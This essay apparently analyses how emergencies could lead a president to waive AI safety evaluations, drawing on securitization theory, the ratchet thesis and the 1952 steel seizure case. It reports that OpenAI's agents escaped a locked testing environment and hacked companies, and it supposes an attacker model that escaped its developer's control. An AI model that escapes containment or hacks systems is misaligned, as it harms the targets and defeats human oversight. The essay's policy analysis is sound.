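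But a president now faces less legal risk than Gross's model requires. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents are at least presumptively immune from prosecution for their official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates who commit federal crimes on his behalf. Civil damages deter little because, as Gross acknowledges, the government almost always pays them for its officials. The remaining deterrents are impeachment, elections and reputation, so in practice his model depends on much the same political limits as Posner and Vermeule's.

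Judging by results is also a problem when the danger is a small chance of a large accident. Suppose an untested AI model has a one in twenty chance of seriously damaging the grid. In nineteen crises out of twenty, the release would do no serious damage, and Congress would probably ratify it. Each approval would make the next president more confident, even though the risk would be unchanged.

Congress could judge the release better if the evaluators kept testing afterward and members waited until day 30 to vote. Members would then know what the tests had found as well as whether the lights had come back on, and they could condemn a reckless release even if it happened to end well.

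Congress could still stop the utilities from using the AI model if the model stayed on the developer's servers and they used it over the internet, because the developer could cut them off within minutes of a vote. But a utility may keep its most sensitive control systems off the internet, and would then need its own copy, which the developer could not cut off remotely. Engineers would have to choose how to provide the model in the first hours of the crisis, probably without considering whether Congress could later stop its use.

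## Securitization theory and the framing of AI as an existential threat

Schmitt, Posner and Vermeule, and Gross mostly ask what a government may or will do once an emergency has begun. Securitization theory covers an earlier stage, when a speaker tries to persuade others that something threatens their survival and so justifies measures they would normally reject. This matters for AI because some speakers say the threat is AI itself, which supports holding models back, while others say it is losing the AI race to China, which supports releasing them sooner.

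### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach became known as the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where it took shape. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they distinguished between issues that governments ignore, those that governments handle through ordinary politics, and those that seem so urgent that politics moves "beyond the established rules of the game". Governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, for example, although traffic accidents kill far more people each year.

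Securitization has five parts:

- A speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister, makes a claim about a threat.
- The claim concerns something that people think has a right to survive, such as a state, an economy or humanity. The theory's term for this is the referent object.
- The speaker says that the threat is existential, so the referent object may not survive unless someone acts at once.
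- An audience accepts or refuses the claim.
- If the audience accepts it, the government can take an exceptional measure that the normal rules would not allow.

Buzan and his co-authors borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use words to do things as well as to describe them. A couple marry by saying "I do", for example, but both of them have to say it. In the same way, a speech about an existential threat is only an attempt at securitization, which the theory calls a securitizing move. Unlike Schmitt's sovereign, who decides alone, the speaker succeeds only if the audience accepts the move.

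The 1998 book lists three conditions that make an audience more likely to accept a claim of existential threat: the speaker has authority, the threat resembles something people already fear, and the claim follows a familiar plot with a point of no return and a way out. In the 72-hour case, the president has the authority and people already fear blackouts, but he would still have to persuade others that the untested model is the way out.

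### Two rival claims about AI

| | AI is the threat | Losing the AI race is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speakers | AI company staff and executives, safety groups | Senior US officials |
| What has to survive | Humanity, or human control over AI | The United States and its military power |
| What threatens it | Models that people cannot control | A China with better models |
| What the claim supports | Testing, slowing or banning models | Building faster and removing checks that cause delay |

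*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published in The New Republic in 2023, is an early and unusually complete version of the first claim. It cites a 5% probability, taken from *The Economist*, that AI would exterminate the human race, and compares the moment to Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt. It argues that the president should declare a national emergency and put government-paid directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. These directors would have no vote, but they could read every internal document about AI development.

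The article's legal argument depends on the size of the threat. To get around the Supreme Court's steel mills ruling against Truman, the writer argued that steel, unlike AI, was not a potential threat to the existence of the state. The writer added that if the Court ruled against the president anyway, he could ignore it in a true emergency, as Lincoln had defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. This closely matches what Buzan and his co-authors describe, since a claim about survival takes the place of legal authority. But the audience refused the claim, as Biden declared no emergency over AI and his AI order later that year fell far short of what the article proposed.

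In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that the signatories' fears ranged from mass unemployment to losing control of AI. The number of signatures later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories thus made public acceptance a condition for lifting the ban, but governments had to accept their claim about the danger before the ban could begin, and no government imposed it.

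### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and its audience

"Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, was harder to ignore because 1,224 of its signatories worked at frontier AI companies. It warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It said competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

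This barely counts as a securitizing move under the theory's definition. The signatories described a serious danger but did not call it existential, and governments can fund research or talk to other countries without breaking any ordinary rule.

The letter's restraint helped it attract signatures. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, approved of the letter partly because people could sign it without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Some signatories went further on their own. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter downplayed the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge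 would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not open a joint statement by promising better commutes. A blunter letter would have justified stronger measures, but fewer senior people would probably have signed it.

The danger became easier to picture a week before the letter, when OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast AI development, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said the world might have to pace AI development.

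Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

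Audiences responded differently. The lead drafters of three state AI safety laws had already agreed that much of the danger was real in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all", but they urged the companies to coordinate and did not ask for emergency powers. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". By November, Amodei was working within ordinary politics, proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

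### The claim that China must not win

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has made the rival claim most forcefully. In June 2026 he described China getting ahead as America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8 he told an audience at a Breitbart News event that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as concluding, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

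Bessent's remarks fit the theory better than the employees' letter does, because a senior official names a threat to the country's survival, a point of no return and a way out. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was addressing Americans who objected to data centers near their homes, and he wasn't talking about safety tests. But his argument could easily be used against a release gate such as a 30-day evaluation, because it implies that nothing matters except winning the race.

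In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) argues that the claim that a country has to lead in AI needs more support than its advocates give it. He asks which capabilities the country has to lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He directs these questions at Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, but only if this doesn't let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Bauschard sees a contradiction in this position, because an AI powerful enough to decide the contest between two countries might not obey either of them.

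A person can fear both unsafe AI and losing the lead to China. Amodei supports restricting chip sales to China to gain time for safety without giving up that lead. But the two fears conflict when a safety test takes time that officials think the country cannot spare.

Unlike Bessent's speech, Trump's order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, mentions no threat, so it is not a securitizing move. The text, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, praises the technology's "limitless opportunities". The newspaper explains the new name as an attempt to change the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. In the theory's terms, Trump was trying to make AI less frightening, which would also make it harder for anyone else to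 present AI as the threat.

The White House fact sheet on the order does mention the AI race. According to the Russian-language summary in 1news.az's *Белый дом*, it credits Trump with repealing Biden's "excessive and harmful" AI measures and with a 2025 plan of more than 90 federal actions to win the race.

Trump could revoke Biden's order with a signature, without anyone having to accept that there was an emergency, whereas people who call AI the threat usually want a new power or agreement. The race claim therefore has an advantage while most release gates are voluntary or rest on executive orders, and a statutory gate would reduce it.

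### Sears on nuclear weapons as a shared threat

Buzan and Wæver later introduced the term macrosecuritization for claims about threats to something larger than a single country, such as humanity. In his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that rivalry between great powers is a major reason such claims fail. Governments that distrust each other come to fear a rival having a weapon and stop treating the weapon itself as a danger to everyone.

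The attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War is the classic case. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority with power over all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither trusted the other enough to act first, and the talks failed even though both governments had said publicly that atomic weapons endangered the world. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

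Bessent's remark that China won't pause follows the same reasoning. Such remarks give the other side a reason to hurry. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, NDTV Profit reports. International relations scholars call this pattern a security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself alarms others and leaves everyone less safe.

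Rival states do sometimes cooperate, however. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly kept a large program. Washington and Beijing were preparing talks on AI safety the month Bessent spoke. Sears's work suggests that a shared view of the danger is possible but fragile, and one would be hard to reach during a foreign attack on the power grid.

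In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argues that China's central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, but that this could undermine its own AI goals. The measures he studies mostly concern money and effort, and none involves suspending a law. This suggests that security language about AI can change what a government does long before anyone declares an emergency.

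### Whose acceptance counts?

Critics have long complained that the theory is unclear about the audience. Stritzel (2007) found internal tensions and too much vagueness in how it connects the speaker, the speech and the audience. It is unclear why anyone has to accept the words if they alone turn an issue into a security matter, or whose acceptance counts if they don't. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* adds that the Copenhagen School assumes the audience only accepts or rejects a claim. This leaves out the audience's influence on the claim itself. The wording of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, for example, already reflected what potential signatories would accept.

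Léonard and Kaunert respond by distinguishing several audiences, each of which may need a different kind of argument. This approach suits a waiver well, because the official who signs it, the developer who supplies the model and the utilities that install it must all agree before day 7, while Congress and the voters need not. The 71% who wanted stricter guardrails could therefore have very little influence on the release, even if they greatly affect the next election.

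A second objection is that the theory can explain any outcome after the fact. The audience must have accepted the president's claim if he waives the test, and refused it if he doesn't. One defense is that the theory's founders wanted to understand how issues become security matters and never promised forecasts. That is fair, but it would make the theory useless here. A better reply is to look for acceptance before the measure is taken, in votes, polls and statements by people who could block it. The theory would then be wrong if the official, the developer and the utilities all accepted the president's claim and he still could not get the model, or if they rejected it and he got the model anyway.

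The original securitization theory also does little to explain waivers that nobody announces. An agency could quietly cut its evaluations from 30 days to 10 without publicly claiming that survival is at stake. Scholars often grouped as the Paris School argue that security policy comes as much from officials' routines as from dramatic speeches.

### One blackout, two possible responses

Under securitization theory, speed in the 72-hour case depends on acceptance. Much of the persuasion would come from the blackout itself, and the developer is already willing. The model would probably reach the utilities by day 7 if the official who has to sign and the utilities' managers also believed that it was the way to end the blackout. They might not, because a blackout in several states, though terrible, would not threaten the country's survival. The president might therefore have to describe it as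 the start of a war.

Whether the president loosens or tightens safety checks depends on which threat people accept. If they see a hostile country exploiting America's hesitation over AI, the evaluation looks like part of the problem and the president waives it. But if investigators announce on day 5 that the attackers used an AI model that had escaped its developer's control, the evaluators could argue that putting a second untested model inside the grid would repeat the mistake. The same blackout might then lead the president to make the evaluation stricter. Posner and Vermeule would also expect him to respond to public fear, but securitization theory focuses more on how people come to fear one threat rather than the other.

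If each claim persuades some of the people whose help the president needs, the release could stall without any legal obstacle or court involvement. For example, a utility's chief engineer could delay it by refusing to install the model. The theory is much less useful for predicting the waiver's legal form. If the testing law had an emergency clause and the president used it, he would still be acting within the ordinary rules, so a strict reader of Buzan and his co-authors might not count the waiver as exceptional.

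The accepted threat would also affect how long the waiver lasted. A waiver justified by the blackout would be hard to defend once the power was back, but a president who justified it by the race with China could use the same argument for each new model, because nobody has said what would count as the end of the race.

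## The ratchet thesis that emergency powers are not fully given back

In the 72-hour case, the president no longer needs the waiver once the power is back on. According to the ratchet thesis, he will probably keep some of it anyway. The best-known version of the thesis comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs, whose *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) is about why the US federal government grew so much in the twentieth century. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank that promotes the book, says the government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures. Higgs attributes much of this growth to national crises, chiefly the two world wars and the Great Depression.

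### Higgs's five stages

Higgs divides a crisis into five stages:

1. **Precrisis normality.** Government grows at its ordinary pace.
2. **Expansion.** The crisis begins, the public wants action, and the government quickly takes on new powers.
3. **Maturity.** The government holds those powers at or near their peak.
4. **Retrenchment.** The crisis ends and the government gives up some of them.
5. **Postcrisis normality.** Ordinary growth resumes, but from a higher level than the old path would have reached.

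The fourth stage matters most, because Higgs has to explain why the government stops giving up powers before it returns to its old path. Part of his answer is that governments hide what a crisis costs by drafting soldiers and fixing prices instead of raising taxes to pay for what they need. Voters then underestimate the cost and object less. The downside of waiving a safety test is also hidden, because no budget records the risk of accidents.

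Higgs's diagram shows a single crisis with a clear end. Hall (2025) describes how she and Christopher Coyne extended the model to "compounded" crises, in which several real or perceived emergencies together enlarge the government, and applied the extended model to nuclear weapons. An AI emergency could easily take this form. If officials saw the attack on the grid as part of a race with China, the emergency would continue after the blackout ended.

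### Why a power might stay

Higgs puts most weight on changed beliefs. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), he cites an example from a biography of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Wartime service gave a generation of ambitious lawyers and academics a taste for power, as well as contacts and attitudes they kept after the war, and some of them ran American foreign policy for decades. Similarly, the officials and engineers who got a model to the utilities in three days might become convinced that three days is enough and later run the testing program.

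Agencies also come to depend on a power. Gross's example is a 1948 Israeli law that let ministers issue emergency regulations. They used it sparingly, and mostly for security, until the 1973 war. From 1974 they used it almost routinely in labor disputes and monetary matters. One scholar described a "narcotic effect", because ordering strikers back to work was so much easier than negotiating with them. Waiving a 30-day evaluation would be similarly convenient for any department that wanted new models quickly. The same kind of dependence could also help to restore the evaluation, because the evaluators would want their job back. But with a budget of $10 million a year, they would probably lose to a large department.

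Court rulings can make an emergency measure part of ordinary law. Gross notes that many constitutional rules apply equally to suspected terrorists and ordinary criminals, so a concession judges make in a terrorism case also weakens protections in ordinary criminal cases. Bradley (2013) describes the same worry that crisis precedents could distort the law in normal times. If a court held that three days of testing met a statutory requirement for "an evaluation", later developers could cite the ruling. A waiver that nobody challenged would set no such precedent, though officials might still copy it.

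People also get used to emergency powers. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations that the Jewish community condemned as the work of a police state. Israel kept the regulations after independence. Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi and tyrannical in 1951. When he later became prime minister, his government reformed only part of them and argued that the country needed special measures.

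Gross's other main example is the right to silence. In 1988 the British government limited it in Northern Ireland, citing terrorism, although the order covered every criminal suspect there. Six years later Parliament extended almost identical limits to England and Wales. Critics objected more strongly this time, but the public had been hearing for years that the right could safely be cut back.

Gross calls a further mechanism "increasing dosages". Each government starts from what its predecessor did in the last crisis, so measures that once seemed extreme become the minimum. If a first attack on the grid led a president to cut one model's evaluation from 30 days to 7, his successor might treat 7 days as normal in the next attack and release a whole group of models untested. The 7-day evaluation would then look cautious. On this account, the second waiver should be broader than the first,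 and also faster because the lawyers would already have a document to copy.

Gross picked these cases because the powers lasted, so they cannot show how often emergency powers do.

### Strict and partial ratchets

In a strict ratchet, power stays at its crisis peak. In a partial ratchet, power falls from the peak but stays above the level it would have reached without the crisis. Higgs describes a partial ratchet, since power does fall in his fourth stage.

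Popular versions often state the claim imprecisely. Mises Wire, a libertarian site, summarizes Higgs as arguing that government retreats after a crisis but never to its previous level. This before-and-after comparison cannot establish either kind of ratchet.

Suppose that officials waive the evaluation for 10% of new models in the year before the attack and for 60% at the peak of the crisis. The table gives four possible outcomes two years later. In each, the last number before the verdict is the waiver rate officials would have reached without the attack.

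| What else was changing | Before | Peak | Two years later | Without the attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testing backlog was growing anyway | 10 | 60 | 25 | 25 | No ratchet |
| Very little | 10 | 60 | 25 | 12 | Partial ratchet of 13 |
| Evaluators were getting faster | 10 | 60 | 10 | 2 | Partial ratchet of 8 |
| Very little, and officials never retreated | 10 | 60 | 60 | 12 | Strict ratchet |

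A before-and-after comparison shows the same rise, from 10 to 25, for the first two outcomes, but the attack caused a lasting rise in only one of them. When evaluators were getting faster, the comparison shows no change even though there was a real ratchet. In the last row it shows a rise from 10 to 60, but you would need to know the peak to tell that officials had never retreated. Even the peak would not show that the attack caused the rise, because the backlog might have pushed the rate up to 60 anyway.

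Nobody can observe what the rate would have been without the attack, so researchers have to estimate it from earlier trends or from similar places that had no crisis.

Higgs complains in the History News Network article that economists usually test his thesis only on government spending, although he always meant it to cover the government's scope and power too. The complaint is fair and applies to AI testing, since a president can waive a test without spending anything. But he also says no econometrician could extract the legacy of Stimson's circle from a statistical series. The thesis becomes harder to prove wrong the more it depends on effects that can't be measured statistically.

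### Posner and Vermeule's objections

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, attack the ratchet thesis because civil libertarians use it to argue that judges should not defer to the executive in a crisis. Their main objection is that the thesis has no mechanism to explain why power rises easily but cannot fall, or why people would agree to an emergency measure if they could foresee that it would last. They think long-term changes in technology and population more plausibly explain the growth of executive power.

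They are probably right that these slower changes explain much of it. Gross himself accepts that modern life had become too complex for legislatures to manage alone, though he thinks emergencies produced sudden leaps in executive power.

Their demand for a mechanism is easier to meet, at least for some powers. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can start an emergency alone, but Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end one over his veto. This imbalance arose from the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling, after the act was passed, so the legislators who passed it could sensibly have agreed to it. An AI testing law that let the president start a waiver but required a new statute to end it would create the same imbalance.

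Posner and Vermeule also argue that there is as much reason to expect a ratchet towards liberty. Individual rights expanded over much the same period as executive power, and Posner and Vermeule reject a ratchet as the explanation for either trend. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004), a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, they argue that a crisis can free a country from an unjust status quo. They say the American Civil War led to the emancipation of the slaves, the Depression to Social Security, and the First World War to votes for women.

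Drug regulation provides an example closer to AI. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred Americans. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the requirement has lasted. If an untested AI model wrecked a power station, Congress might likewise make testing requirements permanently stricter.

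These examples weaken the claim that crises always loosen safety rules or reduce liberty, but they also weaken the claim that crises have no lasting effect. Social Security and the administrative agencies of the 1930s are the kind of permanent growth in government that Higgs had in mind. He regrets that growth and Posner and Vermeule welcome it, so much of their disagreement is about whether the change was good.

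Posner and Vermeule's remaining objection is that even if a ratchet exists, nobody has shown that the new level of power is too high, since the old level may have been too low. An attack on the grid might reveal that evaluators find nearly every serious flaw in the first ten days, in which case permanently cutting testing from 30 days to 10 would be an improvement. This seems right, so showing that a waiver lasted doesn't by itself show that it did harm. But someone would have to check what the evaluators found after day 10, and a government that had stopped testing on day 7 would have no such results.

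### Vermeule on bargaining in a crisis

Vermeule later went further and disputed that frightened legislators hand over too much power in the first place. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule 2008) studies three laws that followed the attacks of 2001 in the United States and of July 2005 in London. He accepts that executives usually gain power after an attack. But he argues that fear, urgency and ignorance also give the executive's opponents bargaining power, so legislatures do not consistently grant more than a rational legislature would. For example, a president who needs a law this week has little time to fight over amendments.

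In all three cases the executive got much less than it had requested:

- On September 12, 2001, the day after the attacks, the White House asked for authority to use force to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism or aggression. Congress limited it to those responsible for the attacks and anyone who harbored them.
- The first draft of the Patriot Act, the main American counterterrorism law of 2001, let the attorney general detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds, without judicial review. The final act allowed seven days and provided for review. House Republicans also insisted on sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless Congress renews it.
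- Tony Blair's government wanted to raise the limit on detaining terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 90. It lost the vote, and Parliament settled on 28.

Vermeule concedes that the executive's requests were partly opening bids, so the cuts may exaggerate how much the executive lost. His evidence still counts against the view that legislatures simply give in.

It is much weaker against Higgs, whose thesis is mainly about what happens after the crisis. A legislature can grant a modest power and never get it back. Vermeule himself notes that Congress later made most of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions permanent. Gross warns that the limits in a law can also weaken over time. Presidents later cited the 2001 authorization to justify fighting the Islamic State, a group that did not exist under that name when Congress voted.

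The bargaining Vermeule describes also requires a president who needs something from legislators. If the testing law already had a waiver clause, the president in the 72-hour case could waive the tests without asking Congress, so legislators would have no bill to amend.

### Two different AI ratchets

A warning that an AI emergency will leave lasting powers behind can refer to the waiver or to the government's control over AI companies. In a **waiver ratchet**, officials keep excusing models from evaluation after the grid is repaired, even though the law may still require 30 days of it. In a **control ratchet**, the government keeps new authority over developers, such as the power to order them to supply a model, to inspect their work or to stop a release.

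Higgs's theory fits the control ratchet better than the waiver ratchet, because he was explaining the growth of government. A waiver ratchet gives the president more freedom from the law but reduces the government's regulation of companies. A study that counted regulations or inspectors might even record it as government shrinking.

Either ratchet can occur without the other, so the 72-hour case could leave the country in any of four positions:

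| | The government keeps its new control | The government gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing stays optional** | Officials can demand untested models, perhaps even from a developer that objects | Each developer decides how much to test |
| **Testing resumes** | Officials have more ways to hold back a model that fails | The same position as before the attack |

The waiver ratchet usually makes AI less safe, unless the test was useless or did more harm through delay than it prevented. The effect of a control ratchet depends on which powers survive and who uses them. A lasting power to stop a release could make up for weak testing, but a lasting power to compel developers to supply AI could make weak testing more dangerous, since a cautious developer's refusal may be the only check left once officials have stopped enforcing the test.

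In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the restored caution lasts about six months, while the Oversight Committee keeps its control over the most powerful systems. Someone who asked only whether the government had kept its emergency powers would miss the loss of the safety check.

The two ratchets also need separate limits. A 14-day sunset clause on the waiver would bring back the evaluation, but officials could still order the developer to hand over its next model as soon as testing ended, whatever the results. To prevent that, Congress would also have to set an end date for the power to give such orders.

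## The 1952 steel seizure case and emergency orders to AI companies

A president needs legal authority to give an AI company orders in an emergency. The leading American case on the source of that authority is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Truman gave the mills back. Lawyers still judge emergency orders by a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in the case.

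### Truman's seizure and the 55 days that followed

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers failed to agree on new contracts. Mediation and a government wage board did not settle the dispute, and the steelworkers' union called a national strike to begin just after midnight on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running.

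The seizure changed little inside the mills. The company presidents stayed on as managers for the government, and the companies could still pay dividends. The main difference was that Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions.

| Date in 1952 | Days after the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | 0 | Truman orders the seizure |
| April 9 | 1 | Truman reports it to Congress; a judge refuses to block it at once |
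| April 30 | 22 | A district court issues an injunction against the seizure; an appeals court suspends the injunction the same day |
| May 3 | 25 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| May 12 | 34 | Argument begins |
| June 2 | 55 | The Court rules against Truman, 6–3 |

In the district court, the government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, relied on the president's inherent powers and not on any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He told Judge David Pine that only elections and impeachment limited those powers. Posner and Vermeule later described the modern presidency in similar terms, but Baldridge was making a legal claim, and Pine rejected it.

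Truman had statutes he could have tried. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him place compulsory orders for military goods and seize a plant that failed to fill them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let him requisition property. The government admitted it had not met the conditions of either law, and called the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days. But Congress had passed that act over his veto, and the union had already postponed its strike for more than 80 days at his request.

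While writing the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed the government to seize plants in an emergency. That made it much harder for Truman to argue that Congress had not considered the idea. If legislators voted down a waiver clause in an AI testing bill, a later court would have similar evidence that they had considered waivers and rejected them.

### Black's opinion and the strike

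In a short opinion for the Court, Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from a statute or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this seizure. Commanding the armed forces did not include taking private property to keep production going, and the duty to carry out laws was not a power to make them. Black added that earlier seizures by other presidents could not take away Congress's power to make laws, which it held "in both good and bad times". His reasoning is close to the business as usual model.

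Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* notes that only two of the six justices in the majority, Black and William Douglas, insisted that a president needs specific authority from a statute or the Constitution. The other four were more willing to accept that a president might act without it in some emergencies. The three dissenters thought that the military and economic emergencies justified Truman's seizure of the mills.

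Truman returned the mills the same day, and the workers walked out. He asked Congress for authority to seize the mills, but Congress asked him to use Taft-Hartley instead, and he refused. The strike lasted 53 days and ended in late July. It hurt arms production but did not cause the national catastrophe that the government's lawyers had called inevitable. A judge who knows this history may be more skeptical of a president who predicts disaster, although in the 72-hour case the blackout has already begun.

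### Jackson's three categories

Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which became more influential than Black's. He sorted presidential actions by their relationship to what Congress has done:

- **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus whatever Congress can give him.
- **Congress is silent.** The president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
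- **Congress has forbidden the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such a crisis. He did not oppose seizures in principle. As Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general in 1941, he had defended the seizure of an aircraft factory during a strike.

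Jackson also discussed Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, the emergency clause that Schmitt had wanted to read broadly. He had prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, and he concluded from the German experience that emergency powers are safe only while someone other than the executive controls them. But he doubted that courts could provide this control alone, and wrote that only Congress could stop its power from "slipping through its fingers".

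### How later courts used the categories

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) gave presidents more freedom to act. To free the American hostages in Iran, President Carter had agreed to end lawsuits by American companies against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, challenged the arrangement. The Supreme Court ruled eight days after hearing argument, because the United States had promised to transfer Iranian assets within weeks.

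The Court found that IEEPA authorized the president to transfer the assets. No statute clearly allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension because Congress had passed related laws and had long accepted similar settlements. Justice William Rehnquist, who clerked for Jackson in 1952, wrote that presidential actions fall along a spectrum and do not always fit neatly into the three categories.

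A president could try the same argument with AI, claiming that Congress knew of the executive's informal dealings with developers and did not object. This would be a weak argument for waiving a statutory test, because presidents have settled claims against foreign governments since the eighteenth century but have no comparable history of setting aside safety laws.

Two later cases concern the third category. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. A president who told a developer to ignore a state AI law without authorization from Congress would probably face the same objection. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the president defied a statute on how passports should record a birth in Jerusalem and won, because the Court held that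 he alone can recognize foreign governments. It would be very hard to show that the president alone can decide which software an American company may release.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Much of what a president could order an AI company to do would depend on the Defense Production Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says that the original act had seven titles and that Congress let four expire in 1953. Those four contained the powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labor disputes and restrict credit. A president today therefore has less power under the act to seize a company's property than Truman had.

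Three titles remain in force. Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production, and Title VII covers definitions, information gathering and voluntary agreements between companies. Title I lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of their other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense.

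As the Institute for Law & AI explains, a priority order carries one of two ratings, DO or DX. Either takes precedence over any unrated order, and DX takes precedence over DO. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company must normally accept a rated order. If the order responds to a disaster that has already happened, the company may have to answer within six hours. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. An executive who willfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison.

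Section 707 of the act also shields companies from damages and penalties for obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer that released an untested model under such an order could claim this protection against fines under a testing law. Whether a court would agree is uncertain, but the claim might be enough to reassure the developer's lawyers on day 5.

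The conditions for using Title I are loose. The president may issue a priority order whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) also says the president must find that the material is scarce and essential. The statute requires that finding for controls on a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so the requirement might not apply to a single order for one AI model.

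Congress may tighten these conditions. The bill that the Congressional Research Service describes would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The limit would hardly matter in the 72-hour case, because the president could declare a national emergency the same morning.

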